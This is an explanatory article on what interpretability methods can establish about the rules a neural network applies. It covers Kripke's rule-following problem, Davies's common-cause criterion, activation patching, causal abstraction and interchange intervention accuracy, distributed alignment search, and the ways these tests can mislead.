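# What interpretability methods can establish about the rules a neural network applies

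## What it means to say that a network applies a rule

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network carries out, so researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover it from the weights and the values the network computes along the way. They often hope to find a rule, meaning a general mapping from inputs to outputs that also covers cases nobody has tested. Examples are addition and modus ponens, the rule that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q".

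A network can pass every addition test it is given and still be applying a different rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known illustration of this problem in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it in detail. In his example, a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right, she should answer 5 to be consistent with her past usage. Kripke granted that the suggestion is wild, but her past sums can't rule it out, because they are the same under both functions. She could reply that she learned a general procedure and not a list of sums, but the sceptic can give the procedure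 a deviant reading too.

Kripke used the example to ask whether there are any facts about what people mean by their words, and most of the later literature concerns that question. A narrower part of the problem also applies to networks. If something adds, whatever fact makes that true must determine the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried, and a finite record of answers cannot do that.

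The rules that could be mistaken for modus ponens are less far-fetched than quus. Suppose a language model (a network trained to continue text) receives the prompt "If the lamp is on, the door is open. The lamp is on. Therefore" and continues with "the door is open". Its output may depend on a match between the second sentence and the condition in the first, or it may depend only on the second half of the conditional, which the network copies. Copying and modus ponens give the same output on every prompt whose premises match, so no number of these prompts can show which rule the network applies. A prompt whose premises don't match can distinguish the two. The premises "If the lamp is on, the door is open. The radio is on" imply nothing about the door, but a network that copies will still output "the door is open".

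The network may instead hold a list of special cases. With 20 sentence letters, there are 20 × 19 = 380 problems of the form "P; if P then Q" in which P and Q differ. Suppose a researcher tests 360 of them and finds no mistakes. If the network could get each of the remaining 20 right or wrong, then 2<sup>20</sup> patterns of behaviour, a little over a million, are consistent with her results. Only one of them matches modus ponens on all 380 problems. For a rule with infinitely many instances, infinitely many other patterns would fit any finite set of test results.

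Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses "conformity" to mean only that behaviour matches a rule. Her example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It conforms both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to a rule about slit and round pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would distinguish between the two rules, so more testing helps if somebody has thought of the rival rule and can produce the picture.

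Preferring simpler rules is a sensible way to choose what to test next, but it does not show which rule a network applies. The philosopher David Lewis relied on roughly this preference in his answer to Kripke. He argued that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, quadding means doing something different, and nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do something different. In his phrase, quadding is "worse by a disjunction". In a network, researchers can look for a part that treats large numbers differently. The result isn't decisive, because a network can depart from addition above some size without such a part, just because its internal quantities stop growing in step with the inputs. Simplicity also needs a measure. Paul Boghossian, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, saw no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties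 and mathematical functions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three measures that researchers might apply to explanations of networks (the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it) and notes that different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

### The four parts of the claim

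The claim "The model reliably applies modus ponens" has four parts: the rule, the scope, the reliability and the internal process. People who disagree about the claim are often disagreeing about different parts of it.

The rule must specify an output for every input under discussion, including, for modus ponens, inputs where it doesn't apply. If the stated rule is only "output Q when the prompt contains both P and 'if P then Q'", a network that copies the second half of every conditional, even when P is absent, satisfies it.

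The scope is the set of inputs and conditions for which someone claims the network applies the rule. It might include only single letters in place of P and Q, or any English sentence, or prompts with a page of irrelevant text between the premises. An input is *in distribution* if it comes from the same source as the data used for training or for the analysis and is sampled in the same way, and *out of distribution* otherwise. Most interesting scopes contain both kinds of input.

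Reliability is how often the network applies the rule within the scope, and it can be stated as an average rate or as a worst case. An average rate is meaningful only if the report of it specifies how often each kind of input occurs. A worst-case claim doesn't require these frequencies, and a single counterexample refutes it. The difference between average and worst-case reliability matters especially for reasoning, because proofs chain steps together. If each application of modus ponens fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a proof with a hundred applications is free of errors only about 37% of the time.

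The internal process is the sequence of steps by which the network supposedly produces its output. Two networks can give the same output for every input in the scope but use different processes, such as a general mechanism in one and a stored list of answers in the other. Someone who cares only about those inputs, and can test them all, may ignore the process. Everyone else needs to understand it, because a correct account of it gives a reason to expect particular outputs on untested inputs.

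A full claim might be that the network outputs Q in at least 99% of randomly chosen prompts where the premises match, and does not output it in at least 99% of those where they don't. This would hold for any two different letters out of the 20, with up to 50 words of other text between the premises, and would happen because one component tests for the match and another then fetches Q. Evidence can support some parts of this claim without supporting the others.

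### What correct answers do establish

Behavioural testing is a good way to estimate a network's average error rate. Suppose that a researcher samples 300 prompts at random and independently from some source, and the network answers all of them correctly. If its true error rate on that source is *p*, the probability of getting no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. This is 4.9% when *p* = 1%, and lower when *p* is higher, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after *n* answers without an error is 3/*n*. Lowering the bound to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 correct answers without an error, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

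The calculation holds whatever goes on inside the network, so it gives no information about the process. It also covers only inputs from the same source as the sample. Suppose that 1 prompt in 200 has a negated condition ("If the lamp is not on, ...") and that the network gets every one of these wrong. Its true error rate is 0.5%, well inside the bound, and a sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of containing no such prompt. If people who negate half their conditions then use the network, its error rate is 50%.

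Budding recounts a real case of this sort. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier with good scores recognised pictures of horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so no test on them could have exposed the problem, however many pictures it used.

Sampling provides almost no positive support for a worst-case claim. A researcher can settle such a claim about the 380 letter problems by running all of them, but she cannot run every 50-word text over a vocabulary of 10,000 words, since there are 10<sup>200</sup> of them.

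### Davies's criterion: a common cause

In papers from 1987 and 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies worked out what applying a rule might involve beyond conforming to it. He wanted to say when a system has *tacit knowledge* of a rule, meaning that the rule describes something at work inside the system even though it isn't written down there. One of his examples is a language of a hundred sentences, each made of one of ten names and one of ten predicates. One speaker might have learned the hundred meanings separately, while another might derive them from the meanings of the names and predicates. Both give the same answers to every question about the language.

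Davies's test is whether a single component or state inside the system helps cause each of several input-output transitions that are instances of the rule. If one does, Budding explains, Davies would call the processing *causally systematic* relative to the pattern the rule describes, and the shared component a *causal common factor*. A lookup table has no common factor, however many of its answers are right, because each input has a separate route to its output.

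The distinction matters in practice because changing one entry in a lookup table changes one output, whereas changing a common factor changes every output that depends on it. For modus ponens over 20 letters, a table has 380 entries, and damaging one of them spoils one problem. A general mechanism would have a part that retrieves the second half of the conditional whatever the letters are, and damaging that part would spoil all 380 problems.

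Davies thought that ordinary neural networks would fail his test. He held that inputs alike in meaning must share some property that causes them all to be processed by the same mechanism, but these networks represent things as patterns across many units, and the patterns change with context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the shared property need not be identical in every case. In modern language models, inputs with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, and she argues that this closeness is enough to activate the same mechanism.

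Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. They altered the weights in one middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city, and the model's answers to reworded prompts about the tower changed as well. In a table with one entry per prompt, changing one entry would leave the others as they were. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and accepts that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take identical paths. The common factor in this experiment links many phrasings of one fact to one city, which is a much smaller generalisation than modus ponens. Modus ponens has to work for any P and any Q, including sentences the network has never processed.

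The common-cause criterion has two limits. First, whether a network meets it depends on the pattern being considered. A network with twenty separate mechanisms, one for each letter that can stand in for P, is systematic relative to each letter but not relative to modus ponens as a whole. Second, a common cause shows that some general process is at work, but not which one. For example, a network that copies the second half of every conditional also has a common cause. To find out which rule the common cause serves, a researcher has to change its value in specific ways and compare the results with what each candidate rule predicts. This is the idea behind *causal abstraction*, the formal matching of an algorithm's variables to a network's internal values.

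### Finite machines that can break

Kripke did not think that looking inside a machine would answer his sceptic. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs the argument from a 1984 lecture by Kripke. A physical machine has limited storage, so it cannot give the product of every pair of numbers, and it sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that agrees with multiplication for inputs below some number larger than the count of particles in the visible universe, and gives zero otherwise. If a machine's outputs match multiplication on every input anyone will ever check, they also match nultiplication on those inputs.

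Kripke rejects the natural answer, that the machine *would* give the product if it never ran out of room or broke, because he holds that "malfunction" is not a physical property. Burgess considers this the crux of the argument. A machine malfunctions only relative to the program it is supposed to run, so the same behavior can be a breakdown under one program and correct under another. For a pocket calculator, people decide which program it is supposed to run by what its designers intended. Kripke was concerned with the brain, which has no such designer. A trained network falls in between, since engineers choose the training data and the goal but not the algorithm, and the data may fit two rules equally well.

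In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler replied that the usual definition of physical computation can meet the objection without circularity. *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz, 2026) presents his example of a wire. If *n* voltage pulses enter one end and nothing interferes, the laws of physics ensure that *n* pulses come out at the other. The wire computes the identity function, and its normal operation can be described using only physics. Ramos-Díaz is unconvinced and imagines a wire that cannot carry long sequences of pulses, along with a function called quidentity that returns any number below 10 unchanged and 0 otherwise. Engineers on Earth would describe the wire as a limited device for identity, but people elsewhere might call it a very good device for quidentity, and he can find no physical fact that proves either party wrong.

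Much of this difficulty goes away for claims about networks once their scope is finite and explicit, though the metaphysical question may well be unresolved. If a claim about the wire covers only sequences of fewer than ten pulses, identity and quidentity agree on every input in scope, and anyone who relies on the wire within that range can ignore the dispute over which one it computes. But nobody can then excuse a failure within the scope as a malfunction. Someone who claims that a network applies modus ponens, and includes prompts of 10,000 words in the scope, has to count failures on those prompts as errors and can't say that the network applies the rule but runs out of capacity. A finite scope can still be vastly larger than any test set, but two rules that differ somewhere within it differ on an input that somebody could run.

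### The parts of a transformer and the ways of testing them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the experiments relevant to Davies's question intervene on their parts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these parts and the methods for studying them. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The examples below use the prompt "If A then B. A. Therefore", for which the correct next token is "B".

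The *residual stream* is the vector, or list of numbers, that the network keeps for each token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the final vector is a sum of contributions that a researcher can examine one at a time. If the vector is (1, 0, 2) and a layer adds (0, 3, 0), the next layer receives (1, 3, 2).

An *attention head* moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream. At "Therefore", a head might put 0.9 of its weight on "B" and so copy "B" to the position where the network produces the next token.

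An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, which Zhang and colleagues call a feed-forward network) processes each token's vector separately. Each unit responds to a certain pattern in the vector by adding another pattern to it. On a prompt about the Space Needle, some units might respond to the name by adding a pattern that makes "Seattle" a more likely output.

A *feature* is a direction in these vectors, or a unit learned from them, that represents something a person can describe. Individual units in the network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a separate network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. One entry might be active whenever the text contains a conditional sentence.

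A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is disabled. Its *faithfulness* is how closely it matches that behaviour. A circuit for the example might consist of two heads, one that detects that the second "A" matches the first and another that copies "B".

*Ablation* means disabling a component, by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average or unrelated value, and measuring how the model's output changes. If accuracy on the 380 letter problems falls from 99% to 10% without a certain head, the behaviour depends on that head across most of the set. This would be unexpected if the model used a lookup table with one entry per problem.

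In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on a donor prompt, saves one component's value, and inserts it into the same component during a run on a base prompt. For example, the base could be "If A then B. A. Therefore" and the donor "If A then C. A. Therefore". If inserting one head's output changes the answer from "B" to "C", that output carries the second half of the conditional. A donor whose premises do not match, such as "If A then B. D. Therefore", can help distinguish modus ponens from copying. If a component tests whether the premises match, inserting its value from this donor should stop the network from answering "B". If the network only copies, no component's value depends on the match, so inserting values from this donor does not change the answer.

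## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal values

Activation patching can distinguish modus ponens from copying because the two rules imply different results when a researcher changes a value inside the network. *Causal abstraction* extends this idea to any algorithm that can be written as a series of steps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory. It notes that researchers already know, in one sense, every causal fact about a network, since its weights and activation functions account for everything it does, but they lack an explanation that a person can follow. Under the theory, a simple algorithm is a faithful explanation if changing a variable in it has the same effect as changing the matching values in the network.

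### The definitions

The theory treats an algorithm as a *causal model*, which consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each one, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. A network is also a causal model, with one variable for each unit. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its mechanism with a fixed value and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

An *alignment* connects the two models. For each variable *X* in the algorithm, it picks out a set of values in the network and a function τ that translates them into a value of *X*. For example, τ might translate any activation above 0 as "true" and any other activation as "false". Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define an algorithm *A* as a *constructive abstraction* of a network *N* under an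 alignment if the following holds for every input *x* and every intervention *i* on the network:

τ(*N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)) = *A*<sub>τ(*i*)</sub>(τ(*x*))

The researcher intervenes on the network and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. She also translates the input and the intervention into those terms, then runs the algorithm with them. The proposed algorithm passes the test only if the two results agree.

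Nobody can try every intervention, because the internal values are real numbers. In practice, researchers only insert values that the network itself computes on some input, which makes each test an *interchange intervention*. Write *N*<sub>*X*←*s*</sub>(*b*) for the network's translated output on a base input *b* when the values aligned with *X* come from a run on a donor input *s*, and *A*<sub>*X*←*s*</sub>(*b*) for the algorithm's output after the same swap. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the two match:

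IIA = (number of pairs with *N*<sub>*X*←*s*</sub>(*b*) = *A*<sub>*X*←*s*</sub>(*b*)) / (number of pairs tested)

### A worked example

Psychologists have long used a task called hierarchical equality to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects (w, x, y, z), and the correct answer is the truth value of "(w equals x) equals (y equals z)", which is True if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes V1 = (w equals x) and V2 = (y equals z), then outputs True if V1 and V2 are the same.

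For example, the base could be (a, a, b, b) and the donor (a, b, c, c). Both pairs in the base match, so V1 and V2 are True and the answer is True. In the donor, V1 is False and V2 is True, so the answer is False. If the algorithm processes the base with the donor's V1, it has V1 = False and V2 = True, so it predicts False. A researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing the internal values aligned with V1 with those from the donor run. If the network outputs False, it agrees with the algorithm on this base and donor. If it still outputs True, the result counts against the algorithm.

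This pair of inputs is a fairly weak test because the donor's own answer is also False, so a swap that carried over everything the network had computed about the donor would pass too. The donor (a, b, c, d) gives a stricter test. Neither of its pairs matches, so its answer is True, the same as the base's. Swapping V1 should still produce False, an answer the network gives for neither input alone.

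The same swaps can also provide evidence against rival algorithms. If the network only stores the first object and leaves the whole comparison to the last step, the answer should stay True after the swap, because the first object is "a" in both (a, a, b, b) and (a, b, c, c).

An IIA has to be compared with the score from a swap that has no effect. After such a swap, the network still gives its usual answer for the base, which counts as a match whenever the base and donor have the same V1. If V1 is True for half of the inputs, half of all random pairs share the same V1, so this baseline is 50%. In a set where 90% of the pairs share the same V1, it is 90%.

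### Finding the values to swap

Swapping individual units often fails, because a network can spread one variable over several units. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes "P and Q" from inputs of 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs True if their sum is more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the units hold about −0.34 and 0.94, which sum to 0.60, so the output is False. On (1, 1), they hold about 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the output is True.

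Suppose a researcher aligns P with the first unit and copies that unit's value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The algorithm now has two true inputs, so it predicts True. But the two units hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network outputs False. The proposed algorithm seems wrong. If she undoes the 20-degree rotation before swapping, the first coordinate is exactly P. Swapping that coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs True.

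The rotation in this example is an *alignment map*, an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's vector in new coordinates. To perform a swap, the researcher computes φ for the base and the donor, replaces the coordinates assigned to *X* in the base with the donor's, and applies the inverse of φ to get a vector that the later layers can use. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the map by training it:

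1. The researcher freezes the network's weights and chooses a layer and a number of coordinates for each variable.
2. She draws base–donor pairs and uses the algorithm to work out the answer that each swap should produce.
3. She rotates the layer's vectors for the base and the donor, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the remaining layers.
4. She measures how far the output is from the algorithm's answer and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. She repeats this over many pairs, changing only the rotation.
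5. She computes the IIA with the finished rotation.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. In the first layer, the algorithm with V1 and V2 reached an IIA between 88% and 100%, depending on the layer's size and the number of coordinates. The best alignment they found by searching over groups of individual units reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS never exceeded 53%, which suggests that the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. The rival algorithm that stores the first object stayed close to 50% in every layer. They measured these accuracies on the same pairs they used to train the rotation and reported the best of three runs, so the high figures are probably somewhat inflated.

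A second experiment shows how a perfect IIA can be misread. The team used BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and a negation reverses the answer. An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 100%. The team then trained another rotation inside the second variable's coordinates to look for something simpler. It split them into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The coordinates therefore held the two words, and the model could have compared them later. In the equality network, the same test for the identity of the first object scored about 51%.

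If a layer holds two words, the later layers might apply a general relation between them or look up each pair in something like a list. Swapping both words together changes the answer correctly in either case, so this result doesn't show that the network applies a general rule.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing values that should be interchangeable. The researcher states which property of the input each component's output depends on, then replaces that output with the same component's output on a random input that has the same property. For components the hypothesis leaves out, she uses the output on any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

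For the base (a, a, b, b), a researcher could take the V1 values from (c, c, d, e), where the first pair also matches, and the V2 values from (f, g, h, h), where the second pair also matches. The answer should still be True. If the V1 values carried information about which objects were present and the later layers used it, many such replacements would lower the network's accuracy.

An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and tests for a particular new answer, while scrubbing keeps the variable fixed and changes everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Scrubbing is therefore good at exposing hypotheses that leave something out, but much worse at exposing ones that include too much. For example, to test the claim that the V1 values depend on the exact identities of w and x, a researcher has to draw replacements from inputs with the same w and x. The network will pass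 that test even if it only uses whether w and x are equal. The theory of Geiger and colleagues covers scrubbing, patching and ablation in one framework, so a researcher can run several of these tests on the same proposed algorithm.

### Unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, as far as interchange interventions can tell, under five assumptions:

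- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never give the same internal vector.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some vector that leads the remaining layers to produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can compute the algorithm even if the network doesn't compute the algorithm's variables itself. Since a layer's vector identifies the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the variables from it, store each one in its own coordinate and store the remaining information in a spare coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can compute the algorithm's new answer from these coordinates and output a vector that makes the later layers produce that answer.

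We assume that the algorithm and the network agree on every input. If the maps are unrestricted, a perfect IIA therefore provides no evidence beyond the network's correct answers, and it can't show which of the rules that fit those answers the network uses.

The theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. They also tried to find such maps by training. On the equality task, rotations worked poorly in the third layer, as Geiger's team had found, but non-linear maps reached nearly 100% in all three layers for the algorithm with V1 and V2. On a network with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most complex maps still reached over 80%.

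They then tested Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on a task about names. Given a text such as "Ana and Ben met at a café. Ben gave a book to", the correct continuation is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of the models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless gave a perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. Such maps could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which fail at the task.

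Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only compares outputs after the swap, so a network can pass the test without being able to do the task. The network only needs to preserve enough information about the names and have internal vectors that produce each name as output. The trained map can do the rest of the computation.

Several safeguards might prevent this, and each depends on an assumption of its own.

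Testing the map on held-out pairs rules out simple memorisation of the pairs used to train it. But Sutter and colleagues did this, and their maps still passed on untrained models. Held-out pairs drawn from the same source as the training pairs share their regularities, so a map that relies on those regularities can still pass.

The IIA was low when the map was trained on one set of names and tested on another. A map that captures how the network represents "the giver came second" should work for any names, so transfer to new names is a much better test of generality. This test assumes that the network keeps the variable in the same place for old and new names. If a map fails to transfer, the algorithm may be wrong, or the network may apply it somewhere else for the new inputs.

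**Random networks.** Repeating the search on an untrained network measures how much of the IIA comes from the search. For Pythia with complex maps, the untrained baseline was 100%, so the same score on a trained model is no evidence that it implements the proposed algorithm. Restricting the search to rotations does not entirely prevent this problem. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS on a random equality network stayed near chance when the hidden layer was small, but its IIA rose once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The comparison also assumes that the search can exploit no more in a trained network than in a random one, which is doubtful because training creates many directions that control the output in orderly ways.

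Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions stops it from carrying out most algorithms by itself. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout. But the restriction assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. If a network does use a non-linear representation, a linear search will miss it, and the low IIA would wrongly count against a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results intuitively more convincing but could not give a formal reason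 for preferring them.

### Directions that control an answer without producing it

Linear maps can also mislead, a problem that Makelov and colleagues described in a 2023 paper on subspace activation patching. For example, suppose a layer holds three numbers (*c*, *g*, *s*), and the network outputs "yes" when *c* + 3*s* is above 0. *g* is a copy of *c* that no later layer uses. *s* is 0 on all ordinary inputs, so the network normally decides its answer from *c*, but changing *s* could change the answer.

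Let the base be (−1, −1, 0), which gives "no", and the donor (1, 1, 0), which gives "yes". Suppose the search picks the diagonal direction halfway between *g* and *s*. Because *g* differs between the two inputs, swapping along this direction moves the base to (−1, 0, 1). The sum *c* + 3*s* is now 2, so the network outputs "yes", just as it would if the researcher had swapped *c*. But the swap left *c* unchanged and instead used the difference in *g* to switch on *s*, a *dormant pathway* that plays no part in ordinary runs.

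Wu and colleagues, who included several of the developers of DAS, replied that such a direction need not be a mistake. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that a direction that really represents a variable can lie partly in a region that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues also argued that DAS explanations remain useful for predicting and controlling the network. That defence is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a network's answers. It helps less with determining which rule the network applies to untested inputs, because a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs cannot be the reason for the network's ordinary answers.

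Sutter and colleagues generalised the problem. They show that an invertible linear map can connect any two directions in a layer if one separates the inputs by some property, the other controls some output, and the inputs are well enough separated. The two directions can be unrelated, and neither has to be dormant. They call the result a *parasite feature* and prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

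The first demonstration used a deliberately absurd rule in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". A one-billion-parameter Pythia model doesn't follow this rule. The researchers trained a map that consisted of a rotation followed by a linear function on just two coordinates. Swapping values along one of those coordinates strongly controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, as if the model followed the rule.

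The second demonstration tests a rule that researchers had seriously proposed. People add two-digit numbers by carrying a one when the units add up to more than 9, and a benchmark for interpretability methods includes a carry variable as a plausible part of how language models add. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers using rotations alone had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right, but the slightly more flexible map produced coordinates that worked well.

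To check whether the model uses those coordinates, Sutter and colleagues removed them. Accuracy on addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as when they removed random pairs of coordinates. The swap could change the model's answer, but the model could add almost as well without the coordinates. They note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on them. Adding this ablation to a swap test can catch many parasite features, provided the network has no backup for the removed part.

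There is also no general test for whether two directions are unrelated. In the gender example, knowledge of English is enough to decide. For the carry variable, the team relied on the ablation and on the fact that the direction that separated the sums was at right angles to the one that changed the answers. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the inputs that favoured a plural verb already lay in the region that produced one.

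### How many algorithms pass

A correct alignment can also have many alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, using two hidden layers of three units each. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is. The team found 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR.

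They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they searched for circuits that reproduce the network's answers without the rest of the network, then for ways to read each unit in those circuits as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Second, they took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each passes every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 distinct alignments to the network.

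Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two to five units raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates.

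Many of these explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* notes more generally that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under corresponding interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable. Uncertainty about location matters less than uncertainty about the algorithm when the claim is about which rule a network applies. But two different algorithms also passed the test in the XOR network.

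XOR is also an unusually permissive test because it has only four inputs, ignoring the small amount of noise the team added. That gives 16 base–donor pairs, and many algorithms can agree on all of them. A task with more inputs gives more chances to reject a wrong algorithm, though it also allows many more algorithms. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show why. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

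They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control the network. The choice between the XOR algorithms makes no difference for predicting the network's answers, because they all give the same answer on every possible input. The choice does matter when the scope includes untested inputs on which two surviving algorithms give different answers. Choosing the simplest one doesn't settle the question, since the team found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks. It is better to find an input on which the surviving algorithms differ and run the network on it.

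### The inputs that a high IIA covers

A high IIA is evidence only about pairs drawn in the same way as the sample. The bound for samples without an error applies here too, so 300 independently drawn pairs that all match support an IIA above about 99%. The 380 letter problems alone form 380 × 380 = 144,400 ordered pairs, and the bound applies to the average over them, not to any particular pair.

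Like an error rate, IIA is an average, so it can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of input. If 1 prompt in 200 has a negated condition, and every swap involving such a prompt fails while the rest succeed, the IIA is still about 99%.

An intermediate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can mean that the algorithm holds exactly on some inputs and fails on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the inputs where it holds in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the answers that the algorithm predicts, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They leave out inputs that the network gets wrong, so their findings apply only to inputs it answers correctly.

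Researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it on a logic task. The correct answer is true if conditions 1 and 2 both hold or if condition 3 holds, and each condition holds half the time. DAS found a place in the middle of the network that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of 78%. The search for groups of inputs showed why this figure was intermediate. In one group, conditions 1 and 2 almost never held together, so the answer depended almost entirely on condition 3. For those inputs, the values at that place could represent condition 3 alone and still appear to carry the final answer.

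A rough calculation supports this reading. Suppose the swapped values carry only condition 3. If condition 3 holds in the donor, which happens half the time, the network and the algorithm both give True. If it doesn't, they agree only when conditions 1 and 2 hold together in both inputs or in neither, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. The IIA was also high in the other group, where conditions 1 and 2 always held together, but every input there has the answer True, so even a swap with no effect would have scored well.

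In 2025, Pîslar and colleagues took a related approach, describing a network with a combination of simple algorithms, each assigned to the inputs on which it works. An algorithm's IIA tends to fall as it covers more inputs, but covering fewer inputs weakens the claim, so researchers need to report which inputs an IIA covers.

That description has to do more than list the inputs on which the swaps worked, because selecting inputs that pass guarantees a high IIA among them. Li and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, one from the truth values of the three conditions and the other from sparse autoencoder features. Both could predict the group for unseen inputs. A researcher can then state the scope before running the swaps, for instance "inputs where conditions 1 and 2 do not both hold", and test the algorithm on new pairs that fit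 the description.

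## Small networks read from their weights, and proofs about them

Even a perfect IIA is evidence only about inputs like those in the sample. A network's weights are the same for every input, so a fact about the weights can establish what the network does on inputs nobody has tested.

Suppose a small transformer takes four numbers as input, each between 0 and 63, which gives 64<sup>4</sup>, or almost 17 million, possible sequences. If position makes no difference, the score an attention head gives one number when attending from another depends only on those two numbers. A researcher can then multiply out the weights to get a table of every score the head can produce, with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. If the scores in every row rise with the number being attended to, the head gives larger numbers higher scores in all 17 million sequences. If she instead recorded the head's activations on 1,000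 random sequences, she could only estimate how often the pattern holds in the rest.

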